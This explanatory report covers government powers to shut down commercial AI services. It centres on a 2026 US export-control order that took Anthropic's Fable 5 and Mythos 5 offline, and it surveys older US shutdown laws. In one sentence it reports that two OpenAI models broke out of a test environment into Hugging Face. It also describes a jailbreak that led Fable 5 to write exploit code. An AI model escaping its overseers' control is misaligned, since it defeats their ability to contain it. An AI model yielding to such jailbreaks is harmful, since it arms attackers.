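# Government power to shut down commercial AI services

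## What does it mean for a government to hold a shutdown power?

A government holds a shutdown power over commercial artificial intelligence (AI) when the law lets it make a company stop or restrict an AI service the company sells. The US government used such a power on June 12, 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Within hours, Anthropic had taken both models offline for everybody. The department relied on export controls, rules that require a government licence before goods, software or technology go to foreign countries or persons. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), describes the order as the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

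Several members of Congress introduced bills on the subject between July and September. California Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a bill requiring shutdown mechanisms nearly two years earlier. In September he set up a panel of experts to study such mechanisms, as The Indian Express reported in *What is a kill switch* (2026).

Officials who want this power worry about misuse and loss of control. Misuse is when a person gets a model to help with something harmful, such as a cyberattack. As far as Anthropic could tell, the June order was about misuse. Loss of control is when an AI system acts against its developer's or operator's intentions and nobody keeps it within set limits. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and got into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anadolu Agency reported that this disclosure was the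 immediate catalyst for the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the House of Representatives. Both worries centre on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

"Kill switch" is the popular name for nearly everything in this area, which causes a lot of confusion because it covers both shutdown orders and shutdown capabilities. A shutdown order is a legally binding government instruction for a firm to stop or restrict a service. A shutdown capability is the technical means, kept by the firm, to stop or restrict its own service on demand. Either can exist without the other. A company may keep an off switch for its own reasons even if no official has the right to demand its use, and a government may order a shutdown that the company has never planned for.

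### How an AI service reaches its users

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called model weights, which are produced by training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. Running a trained model to answer a request is called inference, and for a frontier model it takes many specialised chips in a data centre. The data centre usually belongs to a cloud host, a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft that rents out computing. According to Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*, an explainer for businesses, third-party data centres host nearly all of today's AI systems.

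Users reach a commercial AI model either through an app, such as the Claude.ai website, or through an API (application programming interface), which lets other firms' software send requests to a hosted model. A bank's customer-service assistant, for example, may well be the bank's own app using another company's model. Either way, the user receives only answers. Rozenshtein notes that when a developer serves a model over its own API, the weights never leave the developer's servers. This makes a shutdown power over AI practical, because customers have no copy of the model to keep using.

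Control over the chain is divided between the developer and the company that hosts the model. The developer controls the weights, its own apps and API, and the accounts of its direct customers. The host controls the buildings and machines, and sometimes the running model too. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offered Fable 5 through both a version of Anthropic's own platform and Amazon's model service, Bedrock (AWS, 2026). On Bedrock, according to AWS's documentation page *Data protection*, Amazon copies a developer's software into accounts that the Bedrock team owns and operates and the developer cannot access. Amazon also polices its Bedrock customers and may suspend their access to any model under the terms in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

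When the June order arrived, Anthropic could close its own apps and API, but it had to ask Amazon to revoke access on Bedrock, as InfoQ (2026) reported. LBC quoted Amazon's description of the request as covering "all users in all regions." Carrying out the order therefore took at least two companies, although the government had written only to Anthropic. Restoring access also depended on other companies. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic gave July 1 as the date for its own platform and apps, but for Amazon, Google and Microsoft it could promise only to move as quickly as possible.

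### Who decides, who operates, what goes off

Kill switches come from factory floors, where a worker who sees a machine going wrong presses a button to stop it. The same person decides and acts, and it is obvious what will stop. With a commercial AI service, who decides, who operates the mechanism and what exactly will stop are separate questions. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complain that lawmakers have left it unclear who pulls the trigger and what it shuts off. "Who pulls the trigger" itself covers two people, the one who makes the decision and the one who carries it out at the keyboard.

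A company, an official or a court may decide to shut down a service, but whoever has technical control of the relevant step carries out the decision. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls this party the "intervention owner" and warns that it may not be the developer. Amazon was an intervention owner in June. Most of the political argument has been about who decides. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) criticizes current proposals for settling who should decide to stop a system while neglecting how anyone would do it.

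As for what goes off, the range is very wide:

- **An account.** The firm or the host cuts off one customer and leaves the rest alone.
- **A capability.** The model stays on but no longer does a certain kind of task. Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches the requests. It blocks the technique that had worried the government in over 99% of cases and passes those requests to an older model.
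- **A model.** In June two models went dark while, as Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) assured customers, all its others kept running.
- **A company's whole service.** Every model, app and API of one firm stops.
- **A data centre.** Everything in the building stops, including the work of customers who have nothing to do with the trouble.

Graduated measures are steps short of full shutdown, such as slowing a service, blocking accounts or disabling one capability. The main argument for them is that they do less harm to bystanders. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that disconnecting one chip and disconnecting an entire data centre are both interventions in physical infrastructure, but disconnecting the data centre does far more damage to others.

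Even the term "model" is ambiguous, because it can refer to a product or to a set of weights. An order that names a product could have quite different effects from one that names the weights. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, share the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small number of trusted organisations. The government treated the two products separately when it eased the controls, approving Mythos 5 for some US organisations on June 26, four days before it lifted the controls on both.

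### Four arrangements

The simplest arrangement is a shutdown order alone, where a law lets officials tell a firm to stop and leaves the firm to work out how. The June directive was of this sort. It covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users, including American customers whom the order did not cover. The weakness of this arrangement is that an order can be applied only as precisely as the company's systems allow.

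A legislature can deal with some of this in advance by pairing the power to order a shutdown with a requirement that firms build and maintain the means to carry one out. The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would require large AI firms to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut a system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a firm to use those abilities after a serious incident. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), from Lieu's office, presents these as two provisions, a duty on the firm and an authority for the Secretary.

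Under the bill, the firm would carry out the Secretary's order, and officials would have no direct access to its servers, as Anadolu Agency reported. The German broadcaster DW objected that the scheme would still rely on the cooperation of profit-driven private companies. That is right, but it is less serious than it sounds, because a firm with offices, staff and customers in a country has strong reasons to obey that country's law. Anthropic publicly disputed the grounds for the June order and obeyed it the same evening. One case cannot establish whether a firm would also obey if doing so threatened its survival.

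A law can require that an AI service be capable of being shut down without giving the government power to order a shutdown. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require developers to install a switch but let them decide whether to use it, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). This is closer to a safety equipment rule than to a government shutdown power, although the bill's supporters use the same phrase for it.

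A government can also acquire the power by agreement, when a firm grants it a shutdown option. This is a right to suspend the firm's service, normally given in return for something the firm wants. TikTok, the video app then under Chinese ownership, offered the US government such an option, hoping to stay in the country. The deal, rather than a statute, would set the conditions for using the option, and would bind only the firm that signed. Agreements between AI companies and governments can stop well short of this. The commitments Anthropic published when the June controls ended cover early government access to new models, information about misuse, joint research and a common industry standard, but include no right to suspend a service.

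The remaining arrangement is a government-operated control, which officials can trigger themselves. It is the only one of the four that does not depend on the firm to comply. For example, a regulator with its own credentials to a cloud host's systems could block a model from its own offices. This is probably what most people picture when they hear "kill switch".

### Recalls, licences and injunctions

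Governments stopped companies from selling products long before AI, and people now apply the older terms to AI models. Anthropic protested that a narrow flaw in its safeguards was no cause for "recalling a commercial model", and Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* also uses the word. Shutting down a hosted model is only partly like recalling a car. Car owners have to bring in their recalled cars, and some never do. A hosted model stays with its maker and hosts, so the "recall" is complete as soon as they act, and customers can't choose to keep using the model despite the defect. A recall notice also normally describes the defect to the maker and the public, but according to Anthropic, the June letter gave no specific details of the government's concern.

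A government can close a bank or a restaurant by withdrawing its licence, but Anthropic had no licence to withdraw. According to Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, the White House had chosen voluntary review of new models and disclaimed mandatory licensing ten days before the order. Under export controls, however, the Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement at once, with no public notice or comment beforehand. Sales that were lawful in the morning can therefore require a licence by the evening. The department did not publish its legal basis in June, but Rozenshtein thought it was most likely the export regulations behind such letters.

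An injunction is a judge's order to do something or to stop, normally issued after hearing both sides. With a shutdown order, an official makes the initial decision, and a judge becomes involved only later. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a firm could ask the Secretary to reconsider but would have to comply in the meantime. It could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court. Colgan and colleagues, however, studied whether American authorities could stop a runaway system by cutting its electricity, and concluded that if private firms will not act voluntarily, the realistic way to get a shutdown is through the courts.

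Recalls, licence withdrawals, injunctions and shutdown orders all depend on people to carry them out. An official or a judge tells a firm to do something, and its employees do it because refusing would be worse for the firm.

### Domestic firms, foreign firms and open weights

The location of those people therefore matters a great deal. A government can reach a domestic firm's managers, bank accounts and often its servers, and an order to such a firm can have effects far beyond the border. British customers lost Fable 5 in June because the US government sent a letter to a company in California. Mondaq concluded that heavy reliance on foreign technology is becoming risky in itself for the United Kingdom, especially in AI, where American providers dominate.

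A government has much less power over a foreign firm. It can forbid its own companies to deal with the firm or try to block the traffic, but the service keeps running elsewhere. Britain's export controls, for instance, are mainly meant to keep risky British technology from leaving the country, so they are little help against a service run from abroad. Unless the firm has a local subsidiary or rents local data centres, which would give the government some leverage, an order may be hard to enforce.

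Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights and run them on their own machines, so a government may have no provider to contact. In November 2026 the software developer Simon Willison (2026) was running Qwen 3.8 27B, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on his laptop. Such a copy needs no account or API and runs without an internet connection. A shutdown switch built into local software would work only if it could be reached from outside and the user did not remove it. Charlotte Wilson of the security firm Check Point, speaking of AI in general in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, said that it already runs on phones, laptops and networks, and that anyone who wanted to shut it down would first have to find all of it.

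A developer's nationality and the openness of its weights are separate matters. An American company can publish its weights, and a Chinese open-weight model can run as a paid service in an American data centre, where the US government could order the host to shut it down. A government can also order a domestic developer to take down its download page. Neither order would affect copies that people have already saved.

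## What happened when the US government forced two AI models offline in June 2026?

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9, 2026. By about 10 p.m. on Friday, none of its customers could use either model.

Trouble had been building since April, when Anthropic released the original Mythos, a model that could find unknown software flaws and combine them into working attacks. Anthropic gave it only to selected companies, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their own systems before hackers found the same flaws. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) relays a Washington Post account of how the programme damaged relations with the government. Officials approved a list of 111 trusted organisations, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China.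 The National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 went on sale.

Officials nevertheless let the launch go ahead. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told officials about the launch several times and they did not object. Another person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

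### From a phone call to a shutdown

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. In the week of the launch, Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, that worked on Fable 5, and Amazon told Anthropic about it. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about another matter. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. According to Herrera and Nolan's sources, Jassy also told Bessent that the hacking abilities of every frontier model worried him. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, Axios reported.

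The government's and Anthropic's accounts of Friday differ. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote in a post that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and offered no details of the threat. In both accounts, the government asked Anthropic to act before ordering it to, and Anthropic kept the models up. They differ on whether the company had the time and information to do anything else.

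Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted by News Times, quotes its central requirement that Anthropic obtain an individual licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person anywhere. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic did not comply.

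Bloomberg, which saw the letter, reported that it did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Reuters, which also saw a copy, reported that Lutnick feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get hold of the models. Lutnick probably cited the type of risk that the regulation requires without giving any facts to support it, which would make both reports correct.

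### Why Americans lost access too

The "deemed export" rule treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Anthropic therefore could not comply just by blocking foreign internet addresses. It also had to deny access to foreigners in the United States, such as a Canadian engineer in Seattle, and to many of its own staff.

A passport check would not have been enough either. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, notes that the legal definition of a foreign person excludes lawful permanent residents, so a German with a green card could keep using Fable 5 but a German on a temporary work visa could not. Many users also never log in to Anthropic. As the National Law Review explained to businesses, requests also reach a model through companies' internal tools, sales platforms and automated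 agents. Anthropic then deals with an American company's account and may know nothing about the employee behind the request.

The order took effect immediately and mistakes could be criminal, so the safe way for Anthropic to obey was to turn everything off. With more time, it might have built some kind of check. A licence application was unlikely to succeed, because officials review applications under the regulation Lutnick invoked with a presumption of denial.

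### How serious was the flaw?

Fable 5 was in effect Mythos 5 behind safeguards, and Anthropic had held Mythos back from general release because of what hackers might do with it. The government worried that anyone who got past the safeguards might have the dangerous version. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious almost by definition. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not raise the same concern because none exceeded the level Mythos had set.

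The Amazon researchers had used this bypass to get Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic responded by giving the same tasks to other models. Its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the exploit code, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the order removed only capabilities that attackers could get elsewhere.

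Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a lot at stake, but it had some outside support. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders ask every day and that the government's response was "way out of line" with the findings. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of Lutnick's department, tested the safeguards from before and after the episode. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers agreed that both sets were extremely strong. Officials published no technical findings while the models were offline.

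Anthropic has a much stronger argument than the government about this particular technique. The government still has some reason for concern, because a gap that lets through a harmless task today may let through a worse one once somebody has worked on it. Anthropic answers that it deliberately sets its safeguards to block many harmless requests. A user who gets past them usually gets something from this safety margin, well short of the dangerous material. At the time, nobody had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour.

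Anthropic concedes that somebody will probably find one eventually, and that no developer can make a model fully resistant. If officials may withdraw a model because a bypass exists, they could therefore withdraw every frontier model on the market. A stricter standard would require evidence that a bypass gives attackers something new, and the public record contains no such evidence for Fable 5.

The jailbreak also poorly explains why Mythos 5 was taken offline, since that model had fewer safeguards to bypass and was available only to trusted partners. According to Tom's Hardware, the news site Semafor reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that officials had not mentioned this suspicion in their conversations about the jailbreak.

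### How access came back

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by June 14, but by June 16 the talks had stalled. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many security experts think is impossible. On June 18, four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions, including what criteria he would use to lift the controls and who in the administration would decide (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

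Lutnick partly relented on June 26. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his second letter, which exempted Mythos 5 for organisations on an attached list and for their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign staff also got an exemption. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list included more than 100 American institutions, among them government agencies. Anthropic now had to check only whether a customer was on the list, instead of sorting people by nationality.

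This also meant that Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, returned first. That made some sense, because officials could vet its users but not the general public. Fable 5 stayed under the original controls, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring access on July 1, nineteen days after the first letter. In *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026) reported Lutnick's written account of the terms for Reuters. Anthropic had agreed to look actively for security risks in the models and deal with them, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to work with officials on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. The department kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic did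 not keep its commitments.

The new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique came at a cost to users, because it also stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

### The legal theory

Bloomberg published the June 12 letter four days after Lutnick sent it, so the legal basis is now known. Rozenshtein had called the government's authority plausible on its face, but he wrote that the day before the letter was published. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

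To defend the order, the Commerce Department would have to show that the models are technology covered by export law and that letting a foreigner use them over the internet counts as an export. It would also have to show that there is an unacceptable risk of the models reaching foreign military intelligence, and that the law lets it act by writing to one company without making a rule for the whole industry.

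The least controversial part of Lutnick's letter is that it was addressed to a single company. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has fairly regularly used "is informed" letters to restrict exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Those letters typically require a licence for dealings with particular buyers, whereas Lutnick's covered every foreign person.

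That breadth fits badly with section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, one of the two provisions he relied on. The text is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. The bureau, which runs export controls within Commerce, may require a licence for "specific exports" when there is an unacceptable risk of use by, or diversion to, military intelligence in certain countries. These include China, Russia, Belarus and Venezuela, but not Canada.

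Access for all foreigners everywhere is hard to describe as a set of specific exports. A defender of the order could point to the word "diversion", which covers goods that reach a forbidden user through somebody else, since people can easily share or resell an online account. The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for its fear, but found no precedent for using this provision to impose a worldwide licence requirement.

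Lutnick's other authority was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which deals with emerging technologies essential to national security. It lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls, for example by informing a person that an export needs a licence, but only on technology that the government has already identified through an interagency process that includes public comment. The four House members asked whether Commerce had gone through that process for these models and, if not, what allowed it to skip the process. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

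Section 4817 also forbids controls on anything described in another statute, section 1702(b), which protects "informational materials" from economic sanctions. The Harvard Law Review essay treats this protection as a limit on sanctions law that the export regulations lack. But the cross-reference in section 4817 appears to extend it to controls imposed under that section. It is unsettled whether an AI model or its answers are informational materials.

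It is unclear whether the models count as "technology". In export law, that word means information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and according to Mayer Brown, the letter did not identify any such item. A Biden administration rule had put model weights under export controls, but the Trump administration abandoned it in 2025.

### Is using a model an export?

The government's case is weakest on whether using a hosted model counts as an export, a re-export or a transfer within a country. Both of Lutnick's provisions cover only those activities, so if use is none of them, neither provision applies to ordinary customers, however real the danger.

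The bureau had addressed this question for cloud computing long before. In an advisory opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) determined that providing computing capacity over the cloud is a service outside the export regulations. A 2011 opinion concerned foreign employees who maintain a cloud provider's servers. According to DeButts (2014), it found that their work is not a deemed export of the customers' data, though giving them other controlled technology might need a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2014) confirmed the same approach for online stores where customers use software without downloading it. Each opinion answers one company's question, and the agency may change its position, but businesses had relied on these three for years, and all of them were still on the bureau's website when Mayer Brown wrote.

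The government's best reply is that access may leak some of the technology through distillation, in which a rival sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The Harvard essay responds with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run a translated version called object code. A skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from object code to source code, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover object code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make every chatbot answer an export of the model.

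Rozenshtein suggested that the government could instead treat particular answers as the exported technology, which might include instructions for a cyberattack. This theory is more promising, but it would justify controls on dangerous answers, whereas Lutnick required a licence for the models themselves.

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. The bill was still pending when Lutnick sent his letter. Mayer Brown takes it as a sign that Commerce did not yet have that power. This is decent evidence but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a bill only to remove doubt about whether a power already exists.

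The order had a stronger legal basis for Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the model weights, but it probably went further than the law allows in covering ordinary subscribers.

### A lawsuit without a ruling

Anthropic did not test this in court, but one of its customers tried to. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software to help lawyers draft documents and manage cases, had been building Fable 5 into its products. Legion is American, but some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. On June 23 it sued the federal government in Washington, DC, asking a judge to cancel the order, and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes Legion describing the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

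Part of Legion's case was awkward to prove because the government had never ordered the company to do anything. Its lawyers therefore stressed that Anthropic had cut Legion off only under threat of punishment, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. They also argued that no existing export classification covers access to models in the cloud.

No judge ruled on the shutdown, because Legion dropped the case after the controls ended and access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* confirms. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether a federal agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". That question is still open and may remain so for some time, because an order that lasts less than three weeks can easily end before a court reviews it.

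### Shutdown by letter

Improvising let officials act quickly. Jassy spoke to Bessent on a Thursday, and the models were off by Friday night. A shutdown under a purpose-built law that required a hearing first would probably have taken longer, and that delay would matter a great deal in a real emergency. On June 26, when Fable 5 was still offline, the department's spokesman, Benno Kass, also pointed to how much the department had done in two weeks, Semafor reported.

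Nobody outside the administration could tell what the rules were. Anthropic had no published standard to meet, and its competitors could not work out whether they were next. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile. Some people who want the government to have this kind of power also criticised the decision. Brad Carson, president of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, told MeriTalk that the government must be able to block advanced models in extraordinary situations, but that this decision had not followed a clear and impartial process. Anthropic made a similar argument.

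The lack of a statute also left much to bargaining. Lutnick had imposed controls on two existing models, and he lifted the controls after Anthropic made promises about future models. Those promises may be sensible, but he obtained them while the company's best products were off the market and it was preparing to go public. No court had confirmed that he had the authority to take the models off the market.

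On June 26, the day of the partial exemption, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. An executive order of June 2 had made such cooperation voluntary, but after what had happened to Anthropic, a company might reasonably wonder what would follow if it refused. A person familiar with the matter had already told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime", because companies would not risk a fight with the White House.

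## Which existing US laws let officials stop a commercial service?

Four days after the June order, Shivaram (2026), in *Anthropic incident leaves confusion about Trump administration's AI regulation*, reported widespread confusion about what legal authority the administration had to suspend AI technology. Export controls apply to foreigners' access. Officials would need a different law to stop an American company from serving American customers, and the most likely candidates are laws Congress wrote to deal with telephone networks, economic sanctions and war production. Mondaq calls governments' grounds for shutting down technology "muddled and fragmented", which also describes the American ones.

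### Closing communications in wartime

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 gives the president separate powers to close radio stations and wire facilities. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications § 606*, he may close a radio station after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a need to preserve American neutrality, or a "state of public peril or disaster or other national emergency". He may close a wire facility only after proclaiming a state or threat of war involving the United States. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) describes the whole section as applying in "wartime" or a "national emergency", but a national emergency alone does not allow him to close wire facilities. This matters for AI because requests reach a data centre mainly by cable.

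The section does not define "war" or "national emergency", and the president does not have to convince a judge or Congress before he acts. After he issues the proclamation, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy can use the closure powers on his behalf.

The wire power dates from January 1942, weeks after the United States entered the Second World War. According to a committee report at the time, the president had been able to take over wire and radio systems during the First World War, but that authority had lapsed. The legislators were thinking of telephone and telegraph exchanges, so it is unclear whether a building full of AI chips is a "facility or station for wire communication".

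The Communications Act defines wire communication as the transmission of writing, signs, signals, pictures and sounds by wire or cable, including the facilities and services "incidental to such transmission". A data centre's cables and routers easily fit this definition. Its AI chips fit much less well, because they compute answers, and sending those answers is a separate step. The definition also covers the receipt and delivery of messages, so a government lawyer could argue that it includes a chatbot's servers, which receive questions and deliver answers. But that reading would make any office with a website a wire facility. A court would be more likely to let the president close the data centre's network connections than its computers.

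Closing the connections would cut off the model's users and every other customer in the building, but the model could keep running inside.

The radio power is easier to trigger but would do less. In a national emergency, the president could close mobile phone masts, which would stop some phones from reaching a chatbot but wouldn't affect people with cable connections. Apart from radio stations, the president may close only devices that emit electromagnetic radiation and could serve as navigational aids beyond five miles, so a computer isn't covered just because it emits some radiation, as nearly all do. Congress added these devices in 1951 because an enemy might find them useful.

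The law is old, and a company that wilfully disobeys it faces a fine of at most $5,000. A person can also go to prison for up to a year, or up to 20 years if they meant to injure the United States. The section promises owners compensation when the government uses or controls their facilities, but not when it closes them. A closure of wire facilities must end within six months after the war or threat ends. Congress can set an earlier date by concurrent resolution, which does not need the president's signature, but the Supreme Court's 1983 decision in *INS v. Chadha* makes it doubtful that this power is still valid.

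### The "internet kill switch" bill

In 2010, Senators Joe Lieberman and Susan Collins proposed the Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act, which would have let the president declare a national cyber emergency and order the owners of critical infrastructure to take emergency measures for 30 days at a time. Critics called it an "internet kill switch", and it never reached a vote on the Senate floor.

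The bill provided for orders to companies and gave the government no direct means of shutting off the internet. Matthew Conaty, interviewed in GBH's *How a century old law could be used to assert presidential control* (2025), remembered it as a plan to let the president shut down the entire internet "with the push of a button". The fear of a shutdown was reasonable. In early 2011, Egypt's government cut off the country's internet to suppress protests, a case that the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law mentions alongside the American proposals. When the senators reintroduced their bill that February, they added a sentence denying any federal official the authority to shut down the internet.

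In its report on the 2010 bill, the Senate committee interpreted section 706 as letting the president take over wire communications and "shut a network down", according to *Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act*, in which Rep. Eshoo's office summarized a later bill. If the committee was right, the bill's opponents blocked a limited new power and left a broader old one in place. But the committee's opinion does not bind a court, and the sponsors had a reason to stress the president's existing power, since it made their own bill look moderate. Conaty, who was glad that the bill had failed, told GBH that he knew of nobody campaigning to reform section 706.

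### Cutting off mobile phones

Federal officials have a procedure for shutting down mobile networks during national crises, called Standard Operating Procedure 303 (SOP 303), which they approved in March 2006. A shutdown can cover a single tunnel or bridge, or a whole metropolitan area. A state's homeland security adviser or the Department of Homeland Security's operations centre decides on the shutdown. A federal coordinating centre then checks that the request is genuine and notifies the phone companies, which turn off the service. A similar process turns it back on.

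SOP 303 gives phone companies a way to know that a shutdown order really comes from the government. Any order to shut down an AI service would raise the same problem, though SOP 303 does not mention AI services. Because it is only a procedure, officials would still need a law that let them compel a phone company that refused.

In the best-known American phone shutdown, the San Francisco area's transit agency, Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), cut mobile service in selected stations on August 11, 2011, because it expected protesters to disrupt its stations. BART (2011) said that organisers had planned to coordinate by phone and share the positions of its police, and that crowded platforms would be dangerous. The agency did not follow SOP 303 and cut the service itself, which makes this a case of government-operated control.

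In CDT's *Emergency Petition for Declaratory Ruling*, civil liberties advocates complained that BART had given no prior notice to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) or the state's utilities regulator. They argued that police had long lacked authority to cut off phone service on mere suspicion of a crime, without due process. The FCC opened an inquiry, and its chairman said that any interruption "must meet a very high bar", according to Next TV's *FCC Seeks Comment on Intentional Wireless Service Interruptions*. BART later adopted a policy, with advice from the FCC and the American Civil Liberties Union, that required an approved operational procedure. An earlier draft had left the decision to interrupt service entirely to the general manager.

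The BART shutdown also led the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, to ask Homeland Security for the text of SOP 303. The department refused. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that Homeland Security could withhold most or all of the document, according to the Justice Department's summary, *Elec. Privacy Info. Center v. DHS* (2015). The government had argued that bombers could use the text to get around a shutdown meant to stop them from setting off explosives by phone, or to impersonate the officials who order one. EPIC replied that the department had to identify the people whom disclosure would endanger. The judges thought this unrealistic, because nobody can know in advance who will be near a bomb.

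In EPIC's *Reply Brief*, Rotenberg, Butler and Tran argued that a phone shutdown is dangerous because people in an emergency need to call 911. They traced SOP 303 to an earlier cut-off in the New York subway that left passengers and staff unable to call 911. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2016. The lower court's reason for secrecy would apply to the passwords and verification steps of an AI shutdown system. It is much less convincing as a reason to hide the rules for when officials may order a shutdown, because a bomber gains little from knowing the legal standard.

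### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is the basis of many American sanctions. To use it, the president must identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mainly from outside the United States and declare a national emergency, as the Supreme Court set out in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). The president may then block, regulate or prohibit transactions involving property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest".

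The government could easily show a foreign threat if foreign hackers were using an American model to attack power stations. If the model had instead escaped its developer's control because of a training mistake, the threat would be domestic, and IEEPA would be a poor fit however serious the danger.

The government also has to find a foreign interest in the property. Courts have read this requirement broadly. In 2003 a federal appeals court let the Treasury freeze the assets of the Holy Land Foundation, a charity in Texas, because the Palestinian group Hamas had an interest in them. An AI company's contracts with foreign customers would probably qualify, and the president could forbid the company to serve those customers. It is harder to find a foreign interest in an American's subscription. The government might point to the company's foreign shareholders, but that reading would let it use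 IEEPA against almost any large American company.

TikTok was an easier target because its parent company, ByteDance, is Chinese. In September 2020 the Commerce Department used IEEPA to prohibit five kinds of transaction with the app. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020), app stores could not distribute or update it, other companies could not host it, deliver its content or carry its traffic under contract, and developers could not use its code in their own software. The department planned to shut the app down by forbidding others to supply it, without ordering TikTok itself to do anything. The same method would work on an AI company that depends on a cloud host.

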